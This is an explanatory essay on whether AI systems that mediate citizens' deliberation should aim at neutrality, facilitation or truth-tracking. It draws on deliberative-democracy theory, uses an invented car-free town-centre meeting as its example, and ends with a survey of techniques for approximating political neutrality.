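# Should AI That Mediates Public Deliberation Be Neutral, Facilitative or Truth-Tracking?

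## What does an AI mediator of public deliberation do, and what could it aim at?

An AI mediator of public deliberation is an AI system that acts as an intermediary between people discussing a matter of common concern. It may run their discussion, brief them on the issue, draft a statement that all of them can accept, or condense thousands of written comments into a few pages. Governments, city councils and researchers have tried such systems, and anyone who builds or commissions one has to decide what it should aim at. It could stay neutral between the participants' positions. It could try to improve the discussion, so that everyone has a say and people answer each other's reasons. Or it could try to help the group reach correct conclusions. A mediator can often serve all three aims at once, but they sometimes conflict, and the choice between them can then change what the group hears and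 decides.

### Public deliberation and the forms it takes

Public deliberation is discussion in which citizens weigh reasons about a shared concern, usually before a vote or a recommendation. An ordinary opinion poll, by contrast, records what people already think. In *Deliberative Democracy*, the political scientist James Fishkin says people should form their views through good information, good-faith discussion and a balanced account of the competing arguments. He also calls for political equality, which means considering everyone's views equally.

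Much organised deliberation takes place in a mini-public, a small group of citizens usually chosen by lot so that it mirrors the population. Organisers use a lottery because open meetings tend to attract people with more time and confidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts 733 such processes in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023 in its overview *Innovative public participation*. In Germany, organisers launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026) of citizens' assemblies there.

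A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that hears evidence over several meetings and issues recommendations. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), though some are smaller. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

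In a deliberative poll, a type of mini-public that Fishkin devised, participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, and then answer the survey again. The result is the change in their answers, and they do not have to agree on anything.

### Fishkin's trilemma

These formats are expensive. A deliberative poll needs trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and pay for the participants, and Enríquez and colleagues note that even well-funded ones stop at a few hundred people. Fishkin sees a deeper difficulty, which he calls a trilemma. A democracy should want political equality, mass participation and deliberation, but a design that secures two of them tends to lose the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each case. A large-scale vote is open to everyone and counts them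 equally, but nobody has to think about the issue first. An online forum can have many participants and real discussion, but organised interests may dominate it. A deliberative poll gives its members equal voice and time to think, but leaves out nearly everybody else.

AI mediators are attractive because they might loosen this constraint. If software can do part of the work of facilitators and analysts, each extra participant requires some computing time instead of some hours of a professional's time. Whether discussion on a mass scale would still be deliberation in Fishkin's sense is a separate question.

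### Four tasks

OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, which draws on 50 uses of AI in 22 countries, found that most adoption of AI for citizen participation is still ad hoc or in pilots. Its chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* sorts the tools into nine types, from translation and transcription to "sense-making", the analysis of large amounts of text. Four tasks matter most to the question of what a mediator should aim at, and translation or transcription can support any of them.

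One task is to run the discussion by sharing out turns, asking questions, drawing in quiet members, keeping the tone civil and recapping. A person or AI system that does this is called a facilitator. The work is hard to scale because groups are small. The OECD reports that the usual recommendation for deliberative processes is six to eight people per group. With one facilitator for every eight people, an assembly of 100 needs 13 facilitators and a deliberation among 10,000 needs 1,250. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. The platform's automated facilitator, Alice, distributed speaking time and encouraged everyone to take part.

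A mediator can also inform participants by explaining the issue, answering questions or showing what a proposal would look like. Tessler and colleagues discuss an AI "expert on tap", which could draw on balanced material that people have vetted beforehand or search the web itself. Helsinki tried a visual version in 2023, using an image-generating simulator to work with residents and local businesses on new uses for three central streets that would stay closed to cars in the summer.

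A mediator may also draft a group statement, a text that the members can jointly accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for example, writes such statements from the opinions of small groups. The OECD chapter classifies this system as facilitation, but Tessler and colleagues distinguish drafting from facilitation, with good reason. A facilitator influences who speaks and for how long, whereas a drafter chooses the words that will represent the whole group, and can do so even if the members have never talked to one another.

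The last task, summarising many contributions, involves the most text. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, gathered 1.9 million submissions online. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and according to OECD figures, one that draws 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. Summarising resembles drafting a group statement, but a group statement goes back to the people whose views it expresses, who can reject it, whereas a summary usually goes to officials and the contributors may never check it.

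*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) divides the work differently, into moderation, translation, summarisation, writing assistance and facilitation. It has no separate category for systems that supply facts, which is the task where a mediator's possible aims differ most.

All four tasks give the mediator some influence, called steering, over what the group decides, whether or not anyone intends it. A mediator can steer by calling on one person before another, choosing which study to mention, writing "restrict" instead of "ban" in a draft, or giving only one line of a summary to a complaint that a hundred people made.

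### What an alignment target is

An alignment target is the goal that developers design and train a system to pursue, and the standard by which they judge its behaviour. Developers express it in the system's written instructions, the example responses that human raters reward in training, and the measurements used to determine whether a trial succeeded. These can conflict. For example, if developers instruct a mediator to encourage open discussion but reward it whenever a group reaches agreement, it will probably learn to produce agreement.

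In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the choice of target "the goal problem". They observe that existing deliberation tools pursue different proxies for success. Some chatbots try to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale, common-ground systems try to produce statements that a group will endorse, and moral-advice tools try to improve one person's reasoning. In their example of what can go wrong, a participant moves from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration after a short talk with an AI. The person may have reconsidered, may be tired, or may be deferring to a machine that sounded authoritative. The score is the same in each case, so training a system on it would not favour reconsideration over fatigue or deference.

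Three possible aims recur in the debate about AI mediators: neutrality, facilitation and truth-tracking. Fishkin's account of deliberation already contains the beginnings of each, because it requires a balanced presentation of the arguments, good-faith discussion, and good information.

A **neutral** mediator treats the positions in dispute alike and adds no view of its own. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines political neutrality as the absence of bias and argues that an AI system can get closer to it but never fully achieve it. If so, a mediator can still aim for neutrality.

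A **facilitative** mediator tries to improve the discussion by helping participants have an equal voice, give reasons and understand each other, even if that means treating them differently. For example, it may prompt a silent member three times and never prompt a talkative one. This aim overlaps with neutrality. The OECD describes a facilitator as guiding the process without providing content or directing the outcome. A good facilitator is therefore neutral about the result, even while giving some participants far more attention than others.

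A **truth-tracking** mediator makes the group's beliefs and conclusions more likely to be correct. People disagree about whether a decision that depends on values can be correct, but nearly every policy dispute also involves questions of fact, which a group can get wrong. A mediator can supply facts and correct errors, which requires it to know the answer, or at least the evidence. It can also improve the group's reasoning without knowing the answer, by asking how a speaker knows something, bringing out information that only one member has, or pointing out that two claims cannot both be true. The chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is meant to improve reasoning without pushing users towards a conclusion. Its instructions forbid it to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's stance, or manufacture counterarguments simply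 to challenge the user.

A mediator that supplies facts can mislead a whole group if those facts are wrong. One that only questions the group's reasoning is less likely to do so, but it may let the group settle on a falsehood that no member can recognize.

### An invented example: the car-free town centre

Suppose twelve residents of a town meet to discuss closing its centre to cars. Seven support the closure and four oppose it. The twelfth, who is disabled, has not taken a side and is the only person to ask how people who cannot walk far will reach the shops and the pharmacy. Then one of the opponents says that a similar closure elsewhere halved shop takings.

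The available studies do not support that figure. Cykelviden's *Cyclists and the retail trade* (2023), a Danish review of the literature, covers 33 traffic-calming measures in various countries. Fifteen clearly helped trade and eight clearly harmed it (nine, by the count in the body of the review). The largest fall in turnover that the review quantifies is 15%, on a San Francisco street where conditions for cyclists improved. Yoshimura et al. (2021) found that shops in pedestrian surroundings tend to record higher sales, with most of the benefit going to cafés and restaurants.

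More recent work is also encouraging for the supporters, though the result depends on the method. In *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) examined businesses around three New York sites where the city closed streets to cars on at least four days a week. They found no significant change in visits when they chose comparison businesses by physical distance, but increases of 23.5% to 32.6% when they chose ones that shared few customers with the affected businesses. However, the study measured visits rather than takings, and results from New York may not apply to a small town. The speaker's number looks wrong, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because some schemes do cost shops money. Cykelviden found that this is more likely for shops whose customers come from further away.

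A neutral mediator would next restate the case for the closure, the case against it and the question about access with similar care, and invite replies to each on the same terms. It would attribute the claim about takings to the person who made it, without saying whether it is true.

A facilitative mediator would turn to the disabled resident, because a group of twelve can easily overlook one member. It might ask that resident to describe a typical trip into town, then ask the others how the plan could allow for it. It would also ask a supporter to restate the opponents' fear for the shops in words the opponents accept.

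A truth-tracking mediator would address the claim about takings. If it works by supplying facts, it would say that the available studies do not show a fall by half, but that some schemes did reduce trade, because leaving this out would mislead the group in the other direction. If it works by improving the group's reasoning, it would ask which town the speaker has in mind, what else changed there at the time, and whether anyone knows how far their own shops' customers travel.

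For much of the meeting, the three mediators would look the same to an observer. Each would stop people from shouting each other down, report the seven-to-four split accurately and keep the point about access in any written record. None would normally tell the residents how to vote, although the truth-tracking mediator has the weakest reason not to, since saying that the evidence strongly favoured one option, if it did, might make a correct decision more likely. All three could even ask the speaker where the closure happened and how anyone measured the loss, though the neutral mediator would have to ask the same of supporters who cite figures. They would act differently if the speaker could not answer. The neutral mediator would record the claim as unsourced and move on, the facilitative one would ask what the others make of it, and the truth-tracking one would either present the studies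 or keep the group working on how it could find out.

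## What do theories of deliberative democracy ask of a mediator?

The three mediators in the town-centre example respond differently when a speaker cannot support a claim, and which of them behaves best depends on what public deliberation is for. Political philosophers have argued about that for decades, but Moore points out in *Following From the Front* that facilitation hardly appears in deliberative theory, although practitioners think it essential. Facilitation even seems to conflict with the theory, which values removing obstacles to free argument, because a facilitator starts the discussion, guides it and cuts it short when time runs out. We therefore have to work out what the theory implies for a mediator from broader ideals.

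Most of these demands appear in a well-known formula from the American philosopher Joshua Cohen. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) quotes his view that political outcomes are legitimate only if they could result from "free and reasoned agreement among equals". "Equals" points to inclusion, "reasoned" to reason-giving, and "free" to non-domination, meaning that nobody is subject to a power that can interfere with them at will and that they cannot check. The formula leaves out sound judgement, and theorists disagree about whether it should be included.

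### Inclusion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas starts from the problem that people in modern societies still argue about right and wrong as if there were answers, but no longer share a religion or a way of life that could supply them. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) argues that they still share the practice of arguing, and that this is a sufficient basis for finding answers. Under his discourse principle, a norm (a rule about how people should act) is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a practical discussion.

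Such acceptance counts only if the discussion meets four conditions. It must exclude nobody who could make a relevant contribution and give everyone an equal opportunity to contribute. Participants must mean what they say. They must also be free of coercion, so that only reasons move them to answer yes or no. Habermas thinks that anybody who argues in earnest already takes these conditions for granted. For example, it would be odd to claim that you had won an argument by excluding your opponents from it.

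The conditions on exclusion and opportunity give a mediator a positive duty. In the town-centre meeting, it should notice that the disabled resident's question has gone unanswered and that nobody present speaks for the customers who drive in from the villages.

They also rule out treating predicted agreement as consent. Immanuel Kant had asked each person to test a moral rule alone, by considering whether everyone could will it. Habermas objects that people whose lives differ widely cannot do this for one another by imagination, and that agreement depends on each person's own yes or no, which no one else can give. Suppose a language model reads the twelve residents' opening statements and predicts which plan each of them would accept. If the organisers treated those predictions as consent, they would be repeating Kant's test with better guesses about what others could accept. The predictions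 could help to draft a proposal, but the residents would still have to accept or reject it themselves.

The political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders argued that an equal right to speak can leave some people without an equal voice. Giving reasons in a calm, general and orderly way takes education and practice, which people have in unequal measure. If a discussion rewards only that way of speaking, applying the same rule to everyone favours those who have already mastered it. In Scudder's (2015) summary of their shared argument, restricting discussion to rational argument undermines neutrality and favours those in power over groups that rely on emotional speech or rhetoric. Sanders (1997) concedes that opposing deliberation seems irrational, since deliberation is supposed to settle conflicts by reasons.

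In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also criticizes the idea that deliberating citizens must put aside local loyalties and look for what they have in common. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, she thought that a group guided by this idea easily mistakes the interests of its more powerful members for the common good. The idea also discourages personal stories, which may be the best way for a less powerful member to explain the problem.

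Sanders was more concerned with who gets a hearing. Taking the jury as her model case, she argued from empirical studies that bias and status affect both jurors' standing with one another and the quality of their verdicts. A juror may speak as often and as well as the others and still persuade nobody because of who they are.

If Young and Sanders are right, a mediator must do more than give each resident three minutes to speak. It must also notice when nobody responds to a person's point, and raise that point again. It should let a disabled resident describe a trip to the pharmacy without first asking for an argument. A system that summarises written submissions faces the same problem, because if it extracts only claims with supporting reasons, it will discard much of what people submit as stories.

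A mediator that compensates for disadvantage must first decide who is disadvantaged, and the group may disagree about that. The philosopher Fabienne Peter describes a dilemma for anyone who makes political equality a condition of legitimacy. A demanding standard of equality settles in advance many questions of value that citizens should discuss, while an undemanding one lets people take part as equals in name only.

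A mediator can avoid some of this by responding to what happens in the discussion, such as an interruption or an ignored question, instead of guessing at people's social position. But this will not help someone who stays silent because they have learned from experience that they won't be heard. Sanders thought that deliberation depends on a wider social commitment to equality that it cannot produce by itself, and if that is right, no mediator can fully fix the problem.

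One resident's story about a bad journey does not show what the town should do. Young wanted people to turn private wishes into public appeals to justice, so a mediator following her approach would hear the story and then ask the others what the town owes to anyone in that position.

### Reason-giving

Habermas's other two conditions, sincerity and freedom from coercion, are meant to let the "unforced force of the better argument" decide. An argument has force because a person who sees that it is good finds it hard to keep disagreeing. This force is unforced because it works only through the person's own understanding, unlike threats, flattery, fatigue or the speaker's prestige.

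Cohen describes an ideal procedure based on a similar idea. Its members are free and equal, and they defend proposals with considerations that others, as free and equal people, have reason to accept. "I want to park outside my own shop" is not such a consideration, but "Traders need somewhere to unload" is, because even keen cyclists buy goods delivered by van. The members look for reasons that will persuade everyone, and vote if they find none.

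Habermas also distinguishes an agreement from a contract. People reach an agreement when the same reasons convince all of them, and a contract when each finds the terms advantageous. A mediator that has only approval scores cannot tell the two apart. If all twelve residents give a proposal four out of five, the same reasons may have convinced them all, or each may have received a small concession. A fair bargain may be good enough for the town, but nobody should report it as a shared conclusion.

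Reason-giving requires a mediator to ask for reasons and to connect them, for instance by noting that a supporter has not yet answered the point about deliveries. It forbids the mediator to move people by other means, even towards a true belief. Suppose a system worked out which wording would best persuade each resident that the claim about shop takings was false, and sent each one a different message. All twelve might end up believing something true, but the system would still have bypassed their judgement. Sincerity also requires that a mediator not invent a worried trader to liven up the discussion unless it labels the trader as invented. A mediator that argues its own case becomes a participant, and it is unclear whether a language model can mean what it says in the sense Habermas intends.

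Critics reply that no real deliberation meets this ideal. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, includes a passage in which Cohen acknowledges that his own procedure and Habermas's both assume away inequalities of power for the sake of an idealised model. A real mediator works with people of unequal power, such as employers and employees or landlords and tenants, and with people who are impatient to leave. It may do harm if it behaves as though only arguments affected the discussion.

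Defenders of the model usually say that it serves as a standard for measuring real discussions. This helps a mediator because it explains how an intervention can make a discussion freer. A facilitator removes pressure by stopping an interrupter, and adds it by hinting that sensible people favour the closure. A rough test for telling the two kinds of intervention apart is whether they would still work if the mediator explained them openly. A mediator can say "I am coming back to you because someone cut you off" without weakening the intervention, but "I am describing this plan as moderate because you like moderate things" would probably stop the description from working.

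### Non-domination

A mediator that met every requirement so far might still trouble the philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of an idea of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic. For the Romans, the opposite of a free person was a slave, who lived under a master's will. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit recalls the traditional image of a slave with a kind master. The slave may go for years without a blow or a harsh order. But he does as he likes only because the master lets him, and only the master's character keeps that from changing.

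Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, bases the argument on two definitions. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One agent dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will, even without using it. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to. The worker has some latitude but still depends on the employer's permission.

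These definitions apply directly to mediators. Pettit counts agenda-setting as a way to remove an option, and manipulating how someone understands an option as a way to misrepresent it. A mediator could leave a closure limited to summer weekends off the list of proposals it drafts, or describe the plan as a ban on disabled visitors when it summarises the debate. Training a system to be scrupulously fair makes both less likely, but it does so by improving the master's character. The residents would depend less on that character if they could see what the mediator did with their words, reject its summary, and replace the mediator if they lost confidence in it.

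Pettit thinks groups and organisations can also dominate people. He says lifesavers on a public beach would dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. By the same reasoning, an organiser would dominate participants if it had unlimited power to decide, through a mediator's settings, who was fit to speak.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who shares many of Pettit's concerns, thinks this conception of freedom is too demanding. If people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them, then everyone is always unfree, because their neighbours could always join forces against them. No mediator could pass such a test, since any system might be misused.

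Pettit answers by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from what might come about. An organiser who can rewrite tonight's summary without telling anyone already has power over the residents. If a stranger might one day break into the system, the residents face a risk, which matters in proportion to its probability, but nobody yet dominates them. Pettit also asks only for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A facilitator who may cut a speaker off after three minutes can pass that test, as long as the speaker can object and the others can overrule the decision.

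This reply seems right to me, but it makes the ideal less decisive in small cases. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a society. Communicating with others is one of them, but shortening one comment in the notes of an optional workshop hardly threatens it. If a government made one mediator the only way to be heard on a new law, the same unchecked power would be serious.

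### Sound judgement

A group could meet all three ideals and still close the wrong street. Pure proceduralists would disagree, because they recognize no standard for judging a decision apart from the procedure that produced it. David Gauthier, for example, held that the outcome of deliberative politics constitutes justice and the common good. On this view, a mediator should ask only whether the group reached its decision properly.

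David Estlund, an American philosopher, objects that if fairness were all that mattered, the group could toss a coin, which gives every option the same chance and everyone the same influence. Most people would still rather talk first. The natural explanation is that discussion responds to reasons for and against the options, which makes sense only if some options are better than others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he defends epistemic proceduralism, a position between pure proceduralism and rule by whoever knows best. On this view, a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance and that people can accept from any reasonable point of view, and it keeps this authority even when it is wrong. Similarly, we obey a jury's verdict partly because trials are better than guessing, but a jailer may not release a prisoner just because the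 verdict was mistaken.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that ordinary citizens can do better than chance because of their cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how they see a problem and try to solve it. She draws on a model by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, in which a varied team can beat a team of the best individual problem-solvers because the best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. In a varied team, someone can usually take the next step. In the town-centre meeting, a pharmacist may know when deliveries come, and a wheelchair user knows which kerbs are too high. Landemore also uses the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes.

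Shapiro describes the popular version of this more sceptically. Studies keep finding that most people know very little about public policy, so the thought that two minds are better than one has obvious appeal, "or so it is frequently claimed". The model assumes that its problem-solvers all agree on what counts as a better solution, which is often untrue in politics. The twelve residents disagree because only some would give up a little business for cleaner air, and no amount of diversity will reveal the correct trade-off.

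Landemore's argument gives a mediator reason to bring out what only one person knows, and to ask people what they think before they hear the majority's view. It also gives a reason to include people beyond respect for them, which is that they contribute information. But Estlund denies that knowing more gives anyone the right to rule, however well founded their opinion, because others can reasonably refuse to accept them as an authority. A mediator could therefore tell the residents what the studies found about shop takings, but should not treat knowing more as a reason to decide for them.

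A suspicious reader will still worry about technocracy. Habermas warned in early work against a politics in which experts treat goals such as growth and stability as fixed necessities and advise only on how to reach them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains. Citizens then never get to discuss what kind of growth they want, or why. A mediator could do the same by treating the closure as a question about retail turnover, on which it has studies to cite.

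Habermas's later work suggests that a mediator should treat facts and norms differently. He holds that agreement can only indicate that a factual claim is true, whereas agreement about a norm helps to make the norm valid. Twelve residents cannot make it true that takings fell by half by agreeing that they did. But if they agree after a proper discussion that access for disabled people should come before parking, their agreement is part of what justifies the rule. A truth-tracking mediator therefore has good grounds for assessing factual claims. On norms, it can ask whether the group has been consistent or has overlooked someone, but it has no answer to supply. Facts and norms are harder to separate in practice, since the choice of which facts to mention already reflects a view about what matters.

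### Agreement and open conflict

Habermas and Cohen both treat reasoned agreement as the ideal, though neither expects deliberation always to reach it. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) rejects this ideal. She argues that values conflict in ways reason cannot resolve, so any settlement leaves someone out. In her view, calling the settlement rational hides this exclusion by making the losers look unreasonable. She also argues that no procedure can be purely neutral, because people can follow one only if they already share a good deal in how they live and judge.

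Mouffe's alternative is to turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend those ideas they accept. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". She thinks that democracy needs this contest, and that when politicians suppress it, people turn to angrier and less democratic group identities.

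A mediator that followed her advice would leave room for passion, since she wants to mobilise it for democratic purposes. It would report a seven-to-four decision as a victory for one side and say what the four still want. It would treat any text that everyone can sign with caution. Similarly, Palomo Hernández (2025) finds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's design overemphasises the desirability of agreement.

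This approach gives a group little help in reaching a decision by a deadline. Mouffe accepts compromises as temporary respites in a continuing confrontation, but she says little about how to find them. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, political scientists who take her criticism seriously, try to fill this gap. They suggest that people can keep disagreeing about the answer while agreeing on the nature of their disagreement, which they call meta-consensus. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) later proposed meta-consensus as an ideal outcome of deliberation.

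Meta-consensus comes in three forms. In a normative meta-consensus, each side accepts the other's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently. Supporters of the closure would accept that traders' livelihoods matter, and opponents would accept that clean air matters. In an epistemic meta-consensus, people accept that a disputed belief is credible and relevant. The fear that customers from the villages will stay away would qualify, but an unsourced claim that takings halved might not. A preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options are acceptable and on what the choice between them is about.

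The last of these has a mathematical benefit. Suppose the town is choosing between full closure, weekend closure and no closure, and three equal blocs of residents rank them as follows.

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Weekend | None |
| B | Weekend | None | Full |
| C | None | Full | Weekend |

In a series of two-way votes, full closure beats weekend closure (with A and C), weekend closure beats no closure (A and B), and no closure beats full closure (B and C). Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. This cycle arises because bloc C prefers both extremes to the middle option. If everyone came to see the issue as a question of how much traffic to allow, C would probably rank weekend closure second. Weekend closure would then beat both alternatives, whatever the order of the votes. A mediator that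 helps people agree on what their disagreement is about can thus make the result harder for anyone to rig, including the mediator.

Meta-consensus need not produce a moderate result. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury of twelve people on the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. The jurors had five options, from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted closure, one of the two extremes, and the group had come to see the real choice as closing the road or keeping it open in any form. A mediator trained to look for a middle position would have missed the option most jurors came to prefer.

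Their harder case is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists saw the policy as a question of public health, the Christians saw it as a question of morality, and each side rejected the other's description. Over months of meetings with a human mediator, they came to accept that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral views. They then recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each side still objected to one of these. After they had signed, an argument broke out over whether being gay is a choice, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

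That was good mediation, and it is hard to derive from the ideal of reason-giving, which would favour hearing the argument out. Mouffe would remain uneasy, because the agreement worked by leaving alone the Christians' belief that the state should deny gay people legal protection. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that a meta-consensus can exclude people or result from manipulation, and that its content needs scrutiny. I still think meta-consensus is the better aim for a mediator that drafts texts, partly because participants can check it. Each side can say whether a description of its own position is accurate, whereas people who sign a vague common statement may not discover until later that they meant different things by it.

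### From the ideals to the three aims

None of the ideals belongs to just one of the three aims, but they do not support them equally.

| Ideal | Neutral | Facilitative | Truth-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Supports equal rights to speak, but not identical treatment of people with unequal voice | Strong support | Supports bringing out what only one member knows |
| Reason-giving | Supports keeping the mediator's own weight out of the argument | Supports asking for reasons and replies | Supports better reasoning; allows facts only if people can examine them |
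| Non-domination | Supports fixed rules that anyone can check | Wary of discretion | Wary of an authority nobody can question |
| Sound judgement | Little support where a factual claim is false | Supports it so far as a better discussion gives better decisions | Strong support on facts, much less on values |

Meta-consensus fits best with facilitation, while Mouffe's position fits best with a neutral mediator that lets both sides fight, although she would not believe it was neutral. The cell on reason-giving and truth may matter most for designing a mediator, because it separates the two ways of tracking truth. The mediator can ask speakers how they know something, which both reason-giving and sound judgement support. It can also announce the answer, but only sound judgement supports this unless the mediator also shows its evidence.

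The philosopher Cristina Lafont observes that a commitment to deliberation may not always be compatible with a commitment to democracy, so one may have to give way. A similar conflict arises within a single meeting. When the mediator corrects the claim about shop takings, the group's beliefs become more accurate. But the opponent who made the claim, already in a minority, may stop speaking, and Sanders would expect the group to forgive a confident speaker's error sooner than a hesitant one's. If the mediator lets the claim stand to keep that person talking, the seven supporters and four opponents may base their decision on a falsehood. Asking everyone for their sources eases the problem but favours people who are used to citing them.

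A mediator's accuracy can also weaken the group's control. After it has been right ten times, few residents will check its eleventh answer, and any error or bias in that answer would then pass straight into the decision. Deferring to a reliable source makes sense for the sake of sound judgement, but non-domination gives residents a reason to keep the means and the habit of contradicting it.

The conflict between inclusion and non-domination affects the design most deeply. To draw out a silent member, a mediator needs discretion to judge who is holding back and who has nothing to add. Pettit distrusts this kind of discretion in a master. A timer that gives everyone three minutes leaves no such power to abuse, and any resident can check it with a watch, but it doesn't help the person who will not speak. If the mediator records each prompt with its reason and lets the group overrule it, the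 residents regain some control, but the whole group also sees why a machine thought one of them needed help.

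## Can an AI mediator be neutral?

People who want a neutral mediator often mean different things by "neutral". A timer that gives each of the twelve residents three minutes seems about as neutral as a mediator can be, because it applies one rule to everyone, whatever their view on the town centre. But it also gives the seven supporters of the closure 21 minutes in total, the four opponents 12, and the disabled resident three, so whether it is neutral depends on which meaning is used.

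### Four senses of neutrality

Neutrality of intention means neither the mediator nor the people who configured it act to help one position. Neutrality of procedure means the same rule applies to everyone. Neutrality of effect means no position gains from the mediator's involvement. Neutrality also depends on whether the positions that count are those of the people in the room or those that exist in society.

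The timer is neutral in intention and procedure, but it may not be neutral in effect, because the supporters gain if people find an argument more convincing the more they hear it. The organisers could instead give each side 15 minutes and the undecided resident six. Each supporter would then have just over two minutes and each opponent almost four. Both arrangements apply one rule to everyone, but the alternative divides time equally between the two positions instead of between persons.

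Now suppose the strongest opposition comes from people in the surrounding villages, none of whom are at the meeting. To be neutral between the views in the area, the mediator would itself have to present the villagers' case. That would help one side of the room with an argument nobody present had made.

Neutrality of effect can require at most that any change in opinion comes from the participants' reasons and not from the mediator's leanings. Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so some position will usually gain from a good discussion. To tell the two sources of change apart, researchers would have to compare similar groups under different mediators.

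### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* supports its title with theoretical and technical arguments. The theoretical arguments apply to people as much as to machines. Any response to a political question takes a position, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Moderation is a political position too, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can confirm that an act was neutral, because observers cannot fully know the intention behind it or predict all its consequences.

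One technical argument is that language models learn from text with political leanings and from the ratings of people who have their own. Another is that chance affects what a model writes, so a model that is neutral on average can still favour a side in a particular answer. This is a bigger problem for a mediator than for a chatbot, because small slants in opposite directions may cancel out over a million private chats. The twelve residents get only one summary, and if it leans towards the closure, a summary that leans the other way in another town does not help them.

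These arguments are stronger against some mediators, and in some settings, than others. The point about moderation works against a mediator that looks for the midpoint between two camps, but not against one that puts the same questions to each camp, because it needs no midpoint. Hidden intentions are less of an obstacle with software than with a human chair, because organisers can publish the mediator's instructions and rerun it on the same discussion with the sides swapped. The dependence on tolerance and civility matters less in a citizens' assembly, whose members accept rules of civil discussion when they agree to take part. The paper allows that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who share such values, namely justifying political principles without claiming that one way of life is superior.

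People also have good reason to pursue ideals they cannot fully reach. No sample mirrors a population exactly, but pollsters still try to draw better ones. The paper borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and likewise concludes that developers should try to approximate it.

Degrees of neutrality are hard to compare because neutrality has several scales. Giving the two sides equal time makes the meeting more neutral between positions but less neutral between persons, and we cannot tell whether it is now closer to perfect neutrality overall. Economists have a similar result, called the theory of the second best. If an economy cannot meet one condition for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the other conditions may not bring it any closer.

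Perfect neutrality is impossible, but that is a poor reason to stop aiming for it. It does justify distrusting anyone who simply says that a mediator is neutral. A claim such as "It gives each side 15 minutes and asks both for their sources" is better because the participants can check it.

### Eight approximations

The paper proposes eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality. Four apply to a single output, three to a system's behaviour across many outputs, and one to the ecosystem of AI systems that people use. They are meant for AI systems in general, and some suit a chatbot much better than a mediator.

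| Level | Technique | What the system does | Main cost | Fit for a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | Declines to answer | Withholds useful information | Only when someone asks for its opinion |
| Output | Avoidance | Says something related without answering | Frustrates people and can hint at a view | Poor |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Long answers; somebody must decide what is reasonable | Good for briefing and summarising |
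| Output | Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slanted content can still do harm | Useful as a supplement |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Responds alike whoever is asking | Ignores individual needs | Good for rules |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own leaning | Reinforces what people already think | Unsuitable |
| System | System transparency | Discloses its known biases and their sources | Informed users may still be swayed | Necessary, but not enough |
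| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Leaves users to choose among systems with different leanings | Confusion and contradictory answers | Limited |

Refusal works when a resident asks the mediator which plan it prefers. It doesn't help with the mediator's main tasks, since a summary that leaves out everything contested is useless. Avoiding a question can also suggest an answer to it. In the paper's example, someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the system replies that the current share is 30%. Although the reply only states a fact, people may hear it as an endorsement of that figure.

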